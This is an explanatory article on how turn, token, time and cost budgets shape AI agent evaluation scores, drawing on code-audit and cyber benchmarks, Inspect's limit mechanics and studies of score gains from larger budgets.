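# Turn, Tool-Call, Token and Time Budgets in AI Agent Evaluations, with Code Audits as the Main Case

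## What an agent evaluation measures and why it needs a budget

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a task, outputs a request for an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer or is stopped. An agent evaluation runs an agent on a set of tasks and turns the outcomes into a score. Many of these tasks have no natural end, because an agent can keep looking for a bug indefinitely. The evaluator therefore has to set a stopping point, usually a maximum number of model responses, actions, tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), minutes or dollars. This maximum is the budget, and changing it can change the score for the same model on the same tasks.

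In a code audit, an agent searches a repository, the full collection of a program's source files, for security flaws. It often doesn't know where the flaws are or how many there are, so it's hard to say in advance how much work the audit should take and how large its budget should be.

### From prompt to score

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that makes it an agent. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, executes the model's tool requests, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

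An agent's score can depend a good deal on which model is paired with which scaffold. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 31 published vulnerability reports where the path through the code is long. DeepSeek-V4-Flash located 7 of the 31 vulnerabilities in the OpenHands scaffold and 3 in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 located 2 in OpenHands and 4 in Claude Code. These counts are too small to rank the scaffolds, but they are a reason not to credit a score to the model alone.

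A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and other authors call it a "trajectory". The same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times. A grader (a program, another model or a person) checks the result of each run, and the score is typically the share of runs or tasks that succeeded.

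The basic unit of a run is the turn. Inspect is an evaluation framework maintained by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect documentation, defines a turn as a single model generation, meaning one call to the model and one response. A turn is not the same as a message, because the tool results that follow a response are also messages. A tool call is one request by the model to execute something, and a turn can contain none, one or several.

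Different kinds of tokens have different prices. Input tokens are everything the model reads in a turn, including the whole conversation so far, which the scaffold resends each time. Cached input is the part of that text that the model provider processed and kept in an earlier turn, so reading it again is cheap. Output tokens are what the model writes. Reasoning tokens are the part of the output in which the model works through the problem before it answers or acts, and AISI notes that, as of February 2026, all major providers count them as output.

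### One run, counted four ways

In an invented example, an agent must find a memory flaw in a small tool that unpacks archives, produce a file that triggers it, and write a report.

| Turn | What the agent does | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files; searches for code that copies data into fixed-size memory | 2 | 2,000 | 300 | 8 |
| 2 | Opens three files | 3 | 4,000 | 400 | 10 |
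| 3 | Suspects that the tool trusts a length written in the archive; opens one more file to check | 1 | 14,000 | 1,500 | 31 |
| 4 | Builds the tool and feeds it a malformed archive; no crash | 1 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 145 |
| 5 | Changes the length and tries again; the tool crashes | 1 | 19,500 | 800 | 26 |
| 6 | Writes the report | 0 | 21,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | | 8 | 78,500 | 5,000 | 240 |

The size of this run can be measured as six turns, eight tool calls, 83,500 tokens or four minutes. The agent spent one of those minutes waiting in turn 4, when the provider was rejecting requests because of heavy traffic. The wall time (elapsed clock time) is therefore four minutes, and the working time (which excludes waits the agent didn't cause) is three.

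The token total is much larger than the conversation, which never grew beyond 22,000 tokens, because the scaffold sent much of the same text more than once. Of the 78,500 input tokens, 57,500 were text from earlier turns that the provider could read from its cache. An example price list in AISI's documentation gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and 10 cents per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices the run costs roughly ten cents. The cached text makes up more than two thirds of all the tokens but little more than half a cent of the cost.

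The four measures can also easily diverge. If the model had made its eight calls one at a time, the run would have taken nine turns instead of six, and processing the history three more times would have increased the input tokens. A slower provider could have doubled the minutes without changing the other measures. Printing one very large file adds many tokens but only one tool call.

### What a code audit asks, and how evaluators score it

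Most real projects are larger than the invented tool. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds programs random inputs, found the vulnerabilities, and the developers then fixed them. The median codebase in the benchmark has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading all of it once would take nearly four million tokens, so an agent has to search. It picks out files that look promising, forms a suspicion about one of them, tests it, and reports it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) describes the first steps in the life cycle of a vulnerability in the same order, with discovery followed by a proof of concept, an input that reproducibly demonstrates the flaw.

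Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1, working in OpenHands, was given a short description that named the faulty function in an image-processing program. The agent searched for the name, read the surrounding code, and found a sample file in the right format. It tried to inspect that file with a tool that wasn't installed, installed the tool, and then built a malformed file of its own. This file didn't crash the program, but it did after the agent added one byte. When the researchers withheld such descriptions and left the agent to search freely, the share of target vulnerabilities it reproduced fell from 9.4% to 3.5%.

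The benchmark by Wang and colleagues requires the agent to prove a flaw by submitting an input file that triggers it. The grader runs the file on two versions of the program, one from before the repair and one from after. Both versions include sanitizers, which are checks added by the compiler that make the program crash with a report when it misuses memory. The file counts only if the old version crashes and the repaired version does not. This proof is hard to dispute, but the method works only for flaws that cause a crash, which in this benchmark are memory errors in C and C++ programs. It can also reject real discoveries. The agents produced 759 files that crashed the repaired versions too, and some of these exposed previously unreported flaws.

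The alternative is to compare the agent's written findings with a list of known flaws. This covers logic errors as well as crashes, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. Ji and colleagues require the agent to name both the point where an attacker gets in and the operation where the damage happens, each in the right file and within five lines of the reference. Their agents also receive the title and description of the published report, so the audit is not blind. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have agents review 265 historical code changes that each introduced a vulnerability, with access to the rest of the repository. A judge model then decides whether any finding explains the root cause.

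The rule for what counts as a detection greatly affects the results. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues analysed, the agent had reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong diagnosis. A rule that only checked the file would have counted those as detections. Ji and colleagues use a much stricter rule, but it still checks where the problem is rather than why it is a problem. No list of known flaws is complete, and Yang and colleagues warn that a finding that matches nothing on their list may still be real.

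The scoring method determines what the agent has to finish before its budget runs out. Under proof scoring, it needs enough budget to find the flaw and try to trigger it. Under list scoring, it only has to find the flaw and write a correct paragraph about it, but it can also improve its chances by using more budget and reporting more findings. Yang and colleagues saw something like this with a security scaffold from Anthropic, which found six targets that no model had found in ordinary review. Each of the successful reports contained over a dozen findings.

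### Why evaluators set limits

The most obvious reason for a budget is money. Wang and colleagues estimated that one pass through their benchmark cost about $3,000, or roughly $2 a task, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Repeated runs multiply the cost. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times in each setting.

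Limits also stop runs that are making no progress. AISI gives two reasons for setting limits in Inspect, which are that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing and that a command can hang forever. Wang and colleagues stopped OpenHands after 100 iterations of the loop, and they list agents using up their iterations on unproductive attempts as a common failure.

A budget also makes scores easier to compare. Yang and colleagues set no turn or token limit, only a one-hour timeout, and the models used very different amounts of tokens and time. GLM 5.3 found 198 of the 265 flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 196, but GLM 5.3 wrote about 72,600 output tokens per review and took 20.8 minutes, while Opus 5.5 wrote 7,200 tokens and took 1.4 minutes. The estimated cost of GLM 5.3 was about eleven times that of Opus 5.5. A common limit would at least keep such gaps within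 a fixed bound.

All of this assumes that extra budget would not change the result much. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, spelled out this assumption in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If it's true, a limit saves money and loses almost no information. By their account, it was true of many earlier models, which lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so a bigger budget mostly increased the cost.

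Wang and colleagues' results fit that picture, since their agents succeeded more often in the early steps and failed more often near the limit. But the results can't confirm it, because a run that ends at iteration 100 doesn't show what would have happened by iteration 150. AISI and Irregular report that for frontier models on cyber tasks, the assumption appears to have been breaking down since November 2025.

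### Failures of ability and capped failures

When a limit stops a run in Inspect, the framework still scores whatever the agent has produced, and AISI notes that the verdict is nearly always "incorrect". The final score therefore doesn't distinguish this run from one in which the agent submitted a wrong answer with plenty of budget left. Submitting a wrong answer with budget to spare is evidence that the model can't do the task, at least in that scaffold, whereas a stopped run is a capped failure, which leaves open whether the agent could have succeeded with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing at a single tight budget to judging a human expert under severe time pressure.

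When an agent reaches its budget before finishing a task, the evaluator knows that it needs more than the budget, if it can do the task at all. The closest parallel is probably a test of light bulbs that ends after 1,000 hours with some bulbs still burning. The tester knows that those bulbs last longer than 1,000 hours, but not how much longer. Statisticians call such observations censored. It would be a mistake to assume that every agent stopped by the budget would eventually have succeeded, since some were going in circles and would have continued.

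Tasks that take a skilled person longer also tend to take an agent more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, as AISI argues in *More compute, more capability*. These are often the tasks evaluators most want to know about.

Even without a cap, an agent can fail for reasons other than a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run. Yang and colleagues count a run that ends in an error as a miss. To tell these cases from failures of skill, an evaluator has to record why each run stopped as well as whether it succeeded.

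In the invented audit, a limit of four turns would have stopped the agent just after its first test failed, when it had the right suspicion but no crashing file or report. With five turns, it would have had the crashing file but still no report. That is a success under proof scoring, if the grader collects the file, but a miss under list scoring.

The same uncertainty applies to the overall score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 30. If a limit stopped 5 of the 70 failed runs, a larger budget could have raised the score to at most 35%, assuming the other runs' results stayed the same. If a limit stopped 60 of them, the score could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%.

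## How limits are counted and enforced, and which one ends a run

To tell whether a limit cut a failed run short, a reader has to know which limits applied, what each one counted and what the software did when the run reached it. Evaluation frameworks differ on these points. Inspect is a useful starting point because benchmarks build on it and its documentation covers all three.

### What each limit counts

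Inspect has six built-in limits, which an evaluator can combine freely.

| Limit | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Everything in the conversation: instructions, model responses, tool results | Before each model call and whenever the conversation changes |
| Turn | Model responses | After each response |
| Token | All tokens, unless the evaluator chooses otherwise | At each model call |
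| Cost | Dollars, worked out from token counts and a price list | At each model call |
| Time | Elapsed clock time | All the time |
| Working time | Clock time minus waits | Every so often, for example at model calls |

A single turn can add several messages. The invented audit in the previous section took six turns but produced 16 messages: two opening messages (general instructions and the task), six responses and eight tool results. A limit of 30 messages, the documentation's example, allows 14 turns if the agent makes one tool call per turn, but only six if it makes four. Inspect counts a failed request and its retries as one turn, and it doesn't count calls that only summarise old history to make room.

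An evaluator can count all tokens (the default), only output tokens, or use a formula such as a tenth of the input tokens plus all of the output tokens. The invented audit used 83,500 tokens by the first method, 5,000 by the second and 12,850 by the third. A 50,000-token limit would therefore have ended it early under the first method and left most of the budget unused under the other two. AISI also warns against confusing a token limit on the run with the separate setting that caps the length of a single response.

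A cost limit requires a price list, and it allows cheaper models to do more work. The invented audit, which costs about ten cents with Claude Sonnet 5.5, would cost about half a cent with GPT-6 Luna at the documentation's example prices. A $2 limit would therefore allow nearly twenty times as much of the same work with GPT-6 Luna.

Working time excludes time spent waiting for a free connection, repeating failed requests or waiting for a person to approve an action. It can be too low because it also excludes the time a background command runs during such a wait. AISI therefore advises limiting clock time as well, and gives the example of a ten-minute limit on working time with a thirty-minute limit on clock time as a backstop.

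The six do not include tool calls, although an evaluator can write a custom limit for them. Individual commands can also have their own timeouts. In one of the documentation's examples, a shell command has a three-minute timeout within a fifteen-minute run, so one hung command can't use up the whole run.

Inspect also excludes some model calls made for the evaluator rather than the agent. If a second model monitors the run or approves the agent's actions, its calls don't count towards the token, turn, cost or working-time limits. A run's reported cost can therefore exceed its cost limit.

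### Checks between steps, and the overshoot they allow

UK AISI's programmer reference page, *inspect_ai.util*, describes the message, turn, token and cost limits as "cooperative", meaning the running program has to call the check itself at suitable moments. These limits therefore can't interrupt work in progress. The time limit can, because Inspect cancels whatever is running when the time is up.

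*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) includes eight tasks in which an agent has to improve an existing chip design, each with a budget of tokens, seconds and tool calls. The program that runs the agent checks these budgets cooperatively. It compares usage with the budget before it calls the model and again after a tool finishes, but it doesn't interrupt a model call or a tool in progress. One long response or one long simulation can therefore take the run past its budget, including its time limit, before the next check.

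The overshoot can be as large as one whole step. In the invented audit, the agent had used 41,200 tokens after four turns. Under a limit of 50,000, it could have started the fifth, which brought the total to 61,500, or 23% over. Steps use more tokens as the conversation grows, since the scaffold resends the history every time. An agent with 150,000 tokens of history that passes a check just short of a million will end up at 1.15 million or more. On a cooperatively checked clock, a ten-minute simulation that starts one second before the deadline runs almost ten minutes past it.

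This gives a small advantage to agents that take a few large steps over agents that take many small ones. The advantage probably doesn't matter much when the budget is many times larger than a step, but it could matter in GateTruth, where runs are short (no model's median was above 210,000 tokens). The remedy is to record what each run actually used, which both Inspect and GateTruth do.

GateTruth also limits spending across the whole campaign. By default, the harness stops once the total cost reaches $300, so a late run could in principle end because of what earlier runs had spent. The harness records this as a separate reason for stopping. All the experiments together cost $73.78, so at the default setting this cap can't have stopped any run.

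### What happens to unfinished work

Like Inspect, which scores whatever a stopped run has produced, GateTruth judges a halted agent on the state of its design at that point.

*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve research problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, run in a harness built on Inspect. At the deadline, the harness grades whatever submission exists. For this reason, the instructions tell the agent to produce a valid submission before it starts any long computation, and to keep it valid while improving it. An agent that hits a limit then misses some improvement but still has work to be graded.

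An evaluator could instead give zero to every run that reaches a limit. This is simpler, and it makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can deliver a finished result on time. But it gives no credit for good work done before the limit, so the invented audit would fail at five turns even if the grader had collected the crashing file. The rule most penalizes agents that already have a good answer and keep checking it.

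The two policies differ less than they seem to for an agent that leaves its report until last. If the grader reads only the report and the run ends before the agent writes it, scoring whatever exists means scoring nothing. Two agents that have found the same flaws by the same point can therefore get different scores if only one of them records its findings in the report as it goes.

A score of zero also doesn't show what the agent left behind. Of the 288 runs that Avanesyan and colleagues report, 88 scored exactly zero. The harness had marked 15 of these as valid official submissions, so some of the zeros are complete submissions that did badly. It had marked another 17 as invalid and had no verdict for the other 56.

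An evaluator can also set a limit on part of a run, so reaching a limit doesn't always end the whole run. When one agent uses another as a tool and the second exceeds its own limit, Inspect reports this to the first agent and the run continues.

### The first limit reached is the one that counts

A run with several limits ends when the agent finishes or when it reaches the first of its limits, whichever comes sooner. If the agent would finish at time *T*<sub>done</sub> and would reach its limits at times *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the run ends at

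*T* = min(*T*<sub>done</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …).

The limit with the smallest *T* is the binding limit, and the others have no effect on that run. Which one binds depends on how fast the agent uses each resource, so the same limits can stop different models for different reasons.

Avanesyan and colleagues set limits of 3,600 seconds, 1 million tokens (input plus output), 200 messages and 200 tool calls. Suppose two hypothetical models run under these limits, each starting with 3,000 tokens of instructions and making one tool call per turn. Each of Model A's turns takes 20 seconds and adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 200. Model B reasons at length and starts slow computations, so each of its turns takes 160 seconds and adds 2,500 tokens, of which the model writes 2,000.

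Because the scaffold resends the conversation each time, the total isn't proportional to the number of turns. If the conversation starts with *s* tokens and grows by *g* per turn, and the model writes *w* tokens per turn, then *n* turns use

*ns* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 + *nw*

tokens. After 42 turns, model A has used 995,400, which is just under the limit, so it gets one more.

| | Limit | Model A | Model B |
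|---|---|---|---|
| Completed turns | none | 43 | 22 |
| Tool calls | 200 | 43 | 22 |
| Messages | 200 | 88 | 46 |
| Tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,040,600 | 687,500 |
| Seconds | 3,600 | 860 | 3,600 |
| Binding limit | | tokens | time |

Model A runs out of tokens with three quarters of its hour left. Model B still has tokens when its hour ends in the middle of its 23rd turn. If both have failed at that point, the score doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

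Raising a limit helps only runs that would otherwise end at that limit, and only until they reach another one. A second million tokens would take model A only from 43 turns to 61, because later turns use more tokens than early ones, and would not help model B. A second hour would not help model A, and would give model B only five more turns, because it would run out of tokens after 72 minutes.

In the actual benchmark, the one-hour deadline stopped 15 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36 runs and 14 of MiMo V2.5's, but only 2 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Avanesyan and colleagues caution that these counts don't show how much a longer deadline would have raised the scores. The scores give reason to take that caution seriously, since DeepSeek V4 Pro hit the deadline far more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash and still had the higher average in all three fields.

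### A limit that never binds

The tool-call limit, one of four limits in this benchmark, can't stop a run. Each tool call's result counts as a message, so a run always reaches 200 messages before it reaches 200 tool calls. An agent that makes one call per turn can make 99 calls. Even if it made all its calls in a single turn, the two opening messages and the response would leave room for only 197. Avanesyan and colleagues state in their appendix that the harness records the tool-call budget but doesn't enforce it as a separate stopping condition. A reader who saw only the list of limits might reasonably conclude that the agents could take 200 actions.

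The message limit may not often end a run either. An agent like those in the example, which makes one call per turn and resends the full history each time, would reach 200 messages before 1 million tokens only if each turn added fewer than about 140 tokens, or roughly one short command and a few lines of output. Agents that make many calls at once would reach the message limit sooner.

In a pilot study, the same researchers tried to test whether the limits held scores down. They used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one task, identifying the sprays of particles that come from top quarks. The extended limits were 2.5 hours, 2 million tokens, 500 messages and 500 tool calls. They ran the model at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting, with three runs for each combination.

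| Reasoning effort | Mean score, ordinary limits | Mean score, extended limits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.84 (range 0.652 to 0.931) | 0.941 (range 0.937 to 0.946) |

At low effort, the extra budget made no difference. The binding rule predicts this if, as the researchers report, the low-effort agents stopped early on their own. At high effort, the mean rose by a tenth and the weak runs disappeared, so the ordinary limits may have been cutting those runs short.

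The evidence for that is thin. A larger set of 14 high-effort runs under the ordinary limits included one score of 0.063, and a failure that rare could easily have been missed in the three extended runs. The researchers also changed how they accessed the model between the two series. The pilot also had trouble accessing graphics processors, which may have slowed the computations and so caused some of the cut-offs. Avanesyan and colleagues conclude that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget. Even without these problems, it could not have shown which limit mattered, because they raised all four at once.

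### Converting turns and hours into tokens

Published evaluations state their limits in different units, so it is hard to tell which limits are more generous. McFadyen and colleagues had this problem when comparing their token budgets with common practice. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, typically has a limit of 50 to 250 turns. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has time limits that vary by task from ten minutes to 3.3 hours. Neither leaderboard specifies a token limit.

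They estimated the equivalents from their own runs, which had much larger budgets. For each run, they looked up how many tokens the agent had used when the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts across tasks and runs for each model, then took the median of the models' averages.

| Published limit | Estimated equivalent in total tokens |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns | 473,000 |
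| SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns | about 16 million |
| Terminal-Bench, 10 minutes | about 930,000 |
| Terminal-Bench, 3.3 hours | about 7.3 million |

In these figures, tokens do not rise in proportion to turns or minutes. Five times as many turns correspond to about 34 times as many tokens, or 9,500 tokens per turn at the lower limit and 64,000 at the upper. Most of that increase is expected when the history is resent each turn, since a conversation that grows steadily from almost nothing uses about 25 times as many tokens over five times as many turns. Twenty times as many minutes, however, correspond to only about eight times as many tokens, perhaps because long runs spend a larger share of their time waiting for commands to finish.

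The starting figures are also less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues give 3.3 hours as the longest time limit on Terminal-Bench, but their list of published set-ups shows a two-hour maximum for the paper that introduced the benchmark. If two hours is right, the upper estimate is too high.

The estimates depend above all on which models produced the runs. The runs used six models by Anthropic and OpenAI, all set to high reasoning effort, in a scaffold that replaced old history with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model that writes less would use fewer tokens by turn 250, and a faster one would fit more tokens into 3.3 hours. In the invented example, model A used 301,400 tokens in 22 turns and model B used 687,500. A token limit set at their median, about 494,000, would let model A continue well past turn 22 but stop model B before that turn.

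McFadyen and colleagues use the converted figures only to mark where typical published budgets lie on their graphs, which seems reasonable. Setting a 16-million-token limit and calling it equivalent to 250 turns would be harder to defend, especially for a model that wasn't among the six.

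## How the score changes with the token budget

If the log of a run with a 10-million-token limit records how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer, an evaluator can work out whether the same run would have succeeded within 1 million or 5 million tokens. Doing this for every run gives a score for every budget up to the limit, without any extra runs.

### The success curve

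McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from individual runs. For run *i*, let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the final score, which is 1 if any of the agent's submissions was correct and 0 if none was. Let *κ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the run is

*S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = *s*<sub>*i*</sub> if *κ*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

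The success curve for a whole benchmark is the average over all *N* runs:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*).

Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Four of them first submit a correct answer after 300,000, 900,000, 4 million and 7 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is 20% at 500,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million, so an evaluator who stopped the runs at 1 million tokens would have reported 40% instead of 80%.

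The curve can never fall, because a later wrong submission doesn't cancel an earlier right one. This scoring rule favors the agent, since a user without an answer key would probably take the last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores were lower on most of their benchmarks.

Under the definition, a run that scores 0.5 early and 0.6 much later on a task with partial credit counts as zero until it reaches 0.6. Extra tokens can therefore look more useful than they were.

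The main use of the curve is to see whether it is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the gain over the last doubling of the budget, rescaled to a tenfold increase:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

They treat the curve as having plateaued if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. Since log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.3, this means the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

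This test is strict, and one or two runs can decide the result. With 100 tasks and five runs each, 0.3 points is one and a half runs, so the result still counts as a plateau if there is one success in the second half of the budget, but not if there are two. With 12 tasks and 60 runs, a single late success gives a *g* of 5.5. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention, and it seems best to treat it as one.

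### Cutting a run short on paper

The evaluator gave the agent a limit of 10 million tokens and calculated every point below that limit from the same runs. The score at 1 million tokens, for instance, is what the agent had achieved after using its first million. The agent might have scored differently with a limit of 1 million. According to METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, the two scores agree if each run depends only on the past and not on expectations about the future.

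In a code audit, an agent that expects to have 10 million tokens might sensibly read dozens of files before it tests anything, while one that expects 1 million might test its first suspicion immediately. If evaluators estimated the score at 1 million tokens by cutting off the longer run there, they would see a lot of reading and no findings, and the curve would understate what the agent can do on a small budget. METR says it is unclear how big this effect is in practice.

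A reminder near the end of the budget can have a similar effect. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it plotted several models' performance against tokens, counting runs still unfinished at each point as failures. For some models, the score jumps at the very end because the agent receives a reminder to submit when it has almost run out of tokens. A real run with half the budget would have included that reminder around the halfway point, but the calculated curve doesn't include it there, so some of the apparent gain from the second half of the budget comes from the reminder.

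The same caution applies to curves over time. *ScienceIDE* (2026) ran fifteen agents on scientific programming tasks for up to an hour each. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. These results don't establish that Astra would win a ten-minute test, because the curves are "retrospective completion profiles, not reruns under shorter assigned budgets", and Fable might work differently if it had only ten minutes.

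McFadyen and colleagues' curves are probably less exposed to this problem. The researchers count the first correct submission, so the agent doesn't have to finish the run, and the message it receives after each submission doesn't mention the budget. Still, their scores for typical budgets are points on curves from much longer runs, not results of separate tests with those limits.

### What larger budgets added on five benchmarks

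The study covers three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Besides Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers used FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems, answered with code), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields) and the hard subset of HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against checklists written by physicians). The agent had tools on all of these benchmarks except Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

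An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, a message invited it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In one condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct (or how many points it had earned), and the run ended with the first fully correct answer. To stop agents from repeatedly submitting the same answer, a second model compared the submissions whenever an agent had made three or more in a row without using a tool, and ended the run if they were equivalent. On FrontierMath, it compared submissions even if the agent had used tools in between.

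The design has five runs per task in each condition, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. The table gives the average gain between the typical published budget and the tested cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the ranges differ so much in width.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
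| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose little with extra tokens, but the comparison covers an increase of only 37%. Scaled to a tenfold increase, the gain is between those of the exam and FrontierMath, although an estimate from such a narrow range is rough. According to the plateau test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

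The starting point of 7.3 million tokens is also much larger than the budget most tasks get in the published set-up, because it comes from the benchmark's longest time limit. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points. Most of the gain on these two benchmarks therefore seems to fall within the range of published limits.

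The large gain on FrontierMath, 11.7 points, is equivalent to between one and two problems, because the study used only 12. The gain also varied widely (McFadyen and colleagues report ± 11.0, presumably the spread between models). For the exam, the published limit of 64,000 counts only output tokens, while the study's curve counts all tokens. A run under the published limit could therefore have used somewhat more tokens in total than the starting point in the table, which would make the true gain smaller.

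HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. The scores of all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens, even though the partial-credit rule tends to exaggerate late gains.

### Why some benchmarks gain more than others

A larger budget can help only if the agent would use it. The next table shows that agents in this study often stopped for reasons other than the budget. Its last two columns give the points agents gained by resubmitting, measured from their first submission to the best level they reached.

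| Benchmark | Runs that hit the token cap, no feedback | Runs that hit the token cap, with feedback | Points from resubmitting, no feedback | Points from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.9% | 4.2% | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.5% | 13.2% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 7.9% | 0.3% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.7 | 15.7 |

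On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of runs used up their 30 million tokens, so a higher cap could hardly have changed the score. Nearly all the other failures ended when the repetition check stopped an agent that kept repeating itself. The flat curve therefore means that agents had stopped producing answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to be different, not that they had used 30 million tokens and failed. On Terminal-Bench, however, 39% of unsuccessful runs ended at the token cap even with feedback, which fits with its curve still rising.

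Feedback helps by showing an agent that it should keep looking. Without it, an agent that is confident in a wrong answer keeps submitting that answer until the run ends. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent has no tools and can't easily check an answer. The gain from the larger budget there was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback significantly raised the share of runs that eventually succeeded only on that benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

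According to AISI, extra computation generally helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This explanation fits Terminal-Bench and HealthBench but fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, since agents there can run code and still gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens. Perhaps an agent can't learn enough from its own tests to predict whether the grader's tests will pass, which would also explain why feedback from the grader helped.

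On HealthBench, agents improved by resubmitting even though their success curve was flat. They made 90% of that improvement within three submissions, which used few tokens. Further submissions often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a larger budget is of little use to an agent that can't tell which of its answers is best.

In a code audit with proof scoring, the agent can see whether its file crashes the program, which is close to feedback on correctness. List scoring gives no such signal when a description is wrong. Extra tokens would therefore probably help more under proof scoring, though none of these experiments tested that on audits.

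### Cyber tasks keep rewarding larger budgets

AISI's main cyber suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agent can try an attack and see whether it works. In the joint study with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, which limited its runs by turns, also saw gains from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they tested on the suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

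Success in these tasks rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI mentions a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while the last takes about 25 million.

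Individual runs were still fairly cheap at the 50-million-token limit, where AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The cost comes from running many tasks several times. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could shift with more data.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on a much longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run, at any budget, reached step 22.

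Stronger models have since completed the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have given them all a completion rate of zero, including those that can complete the attack.

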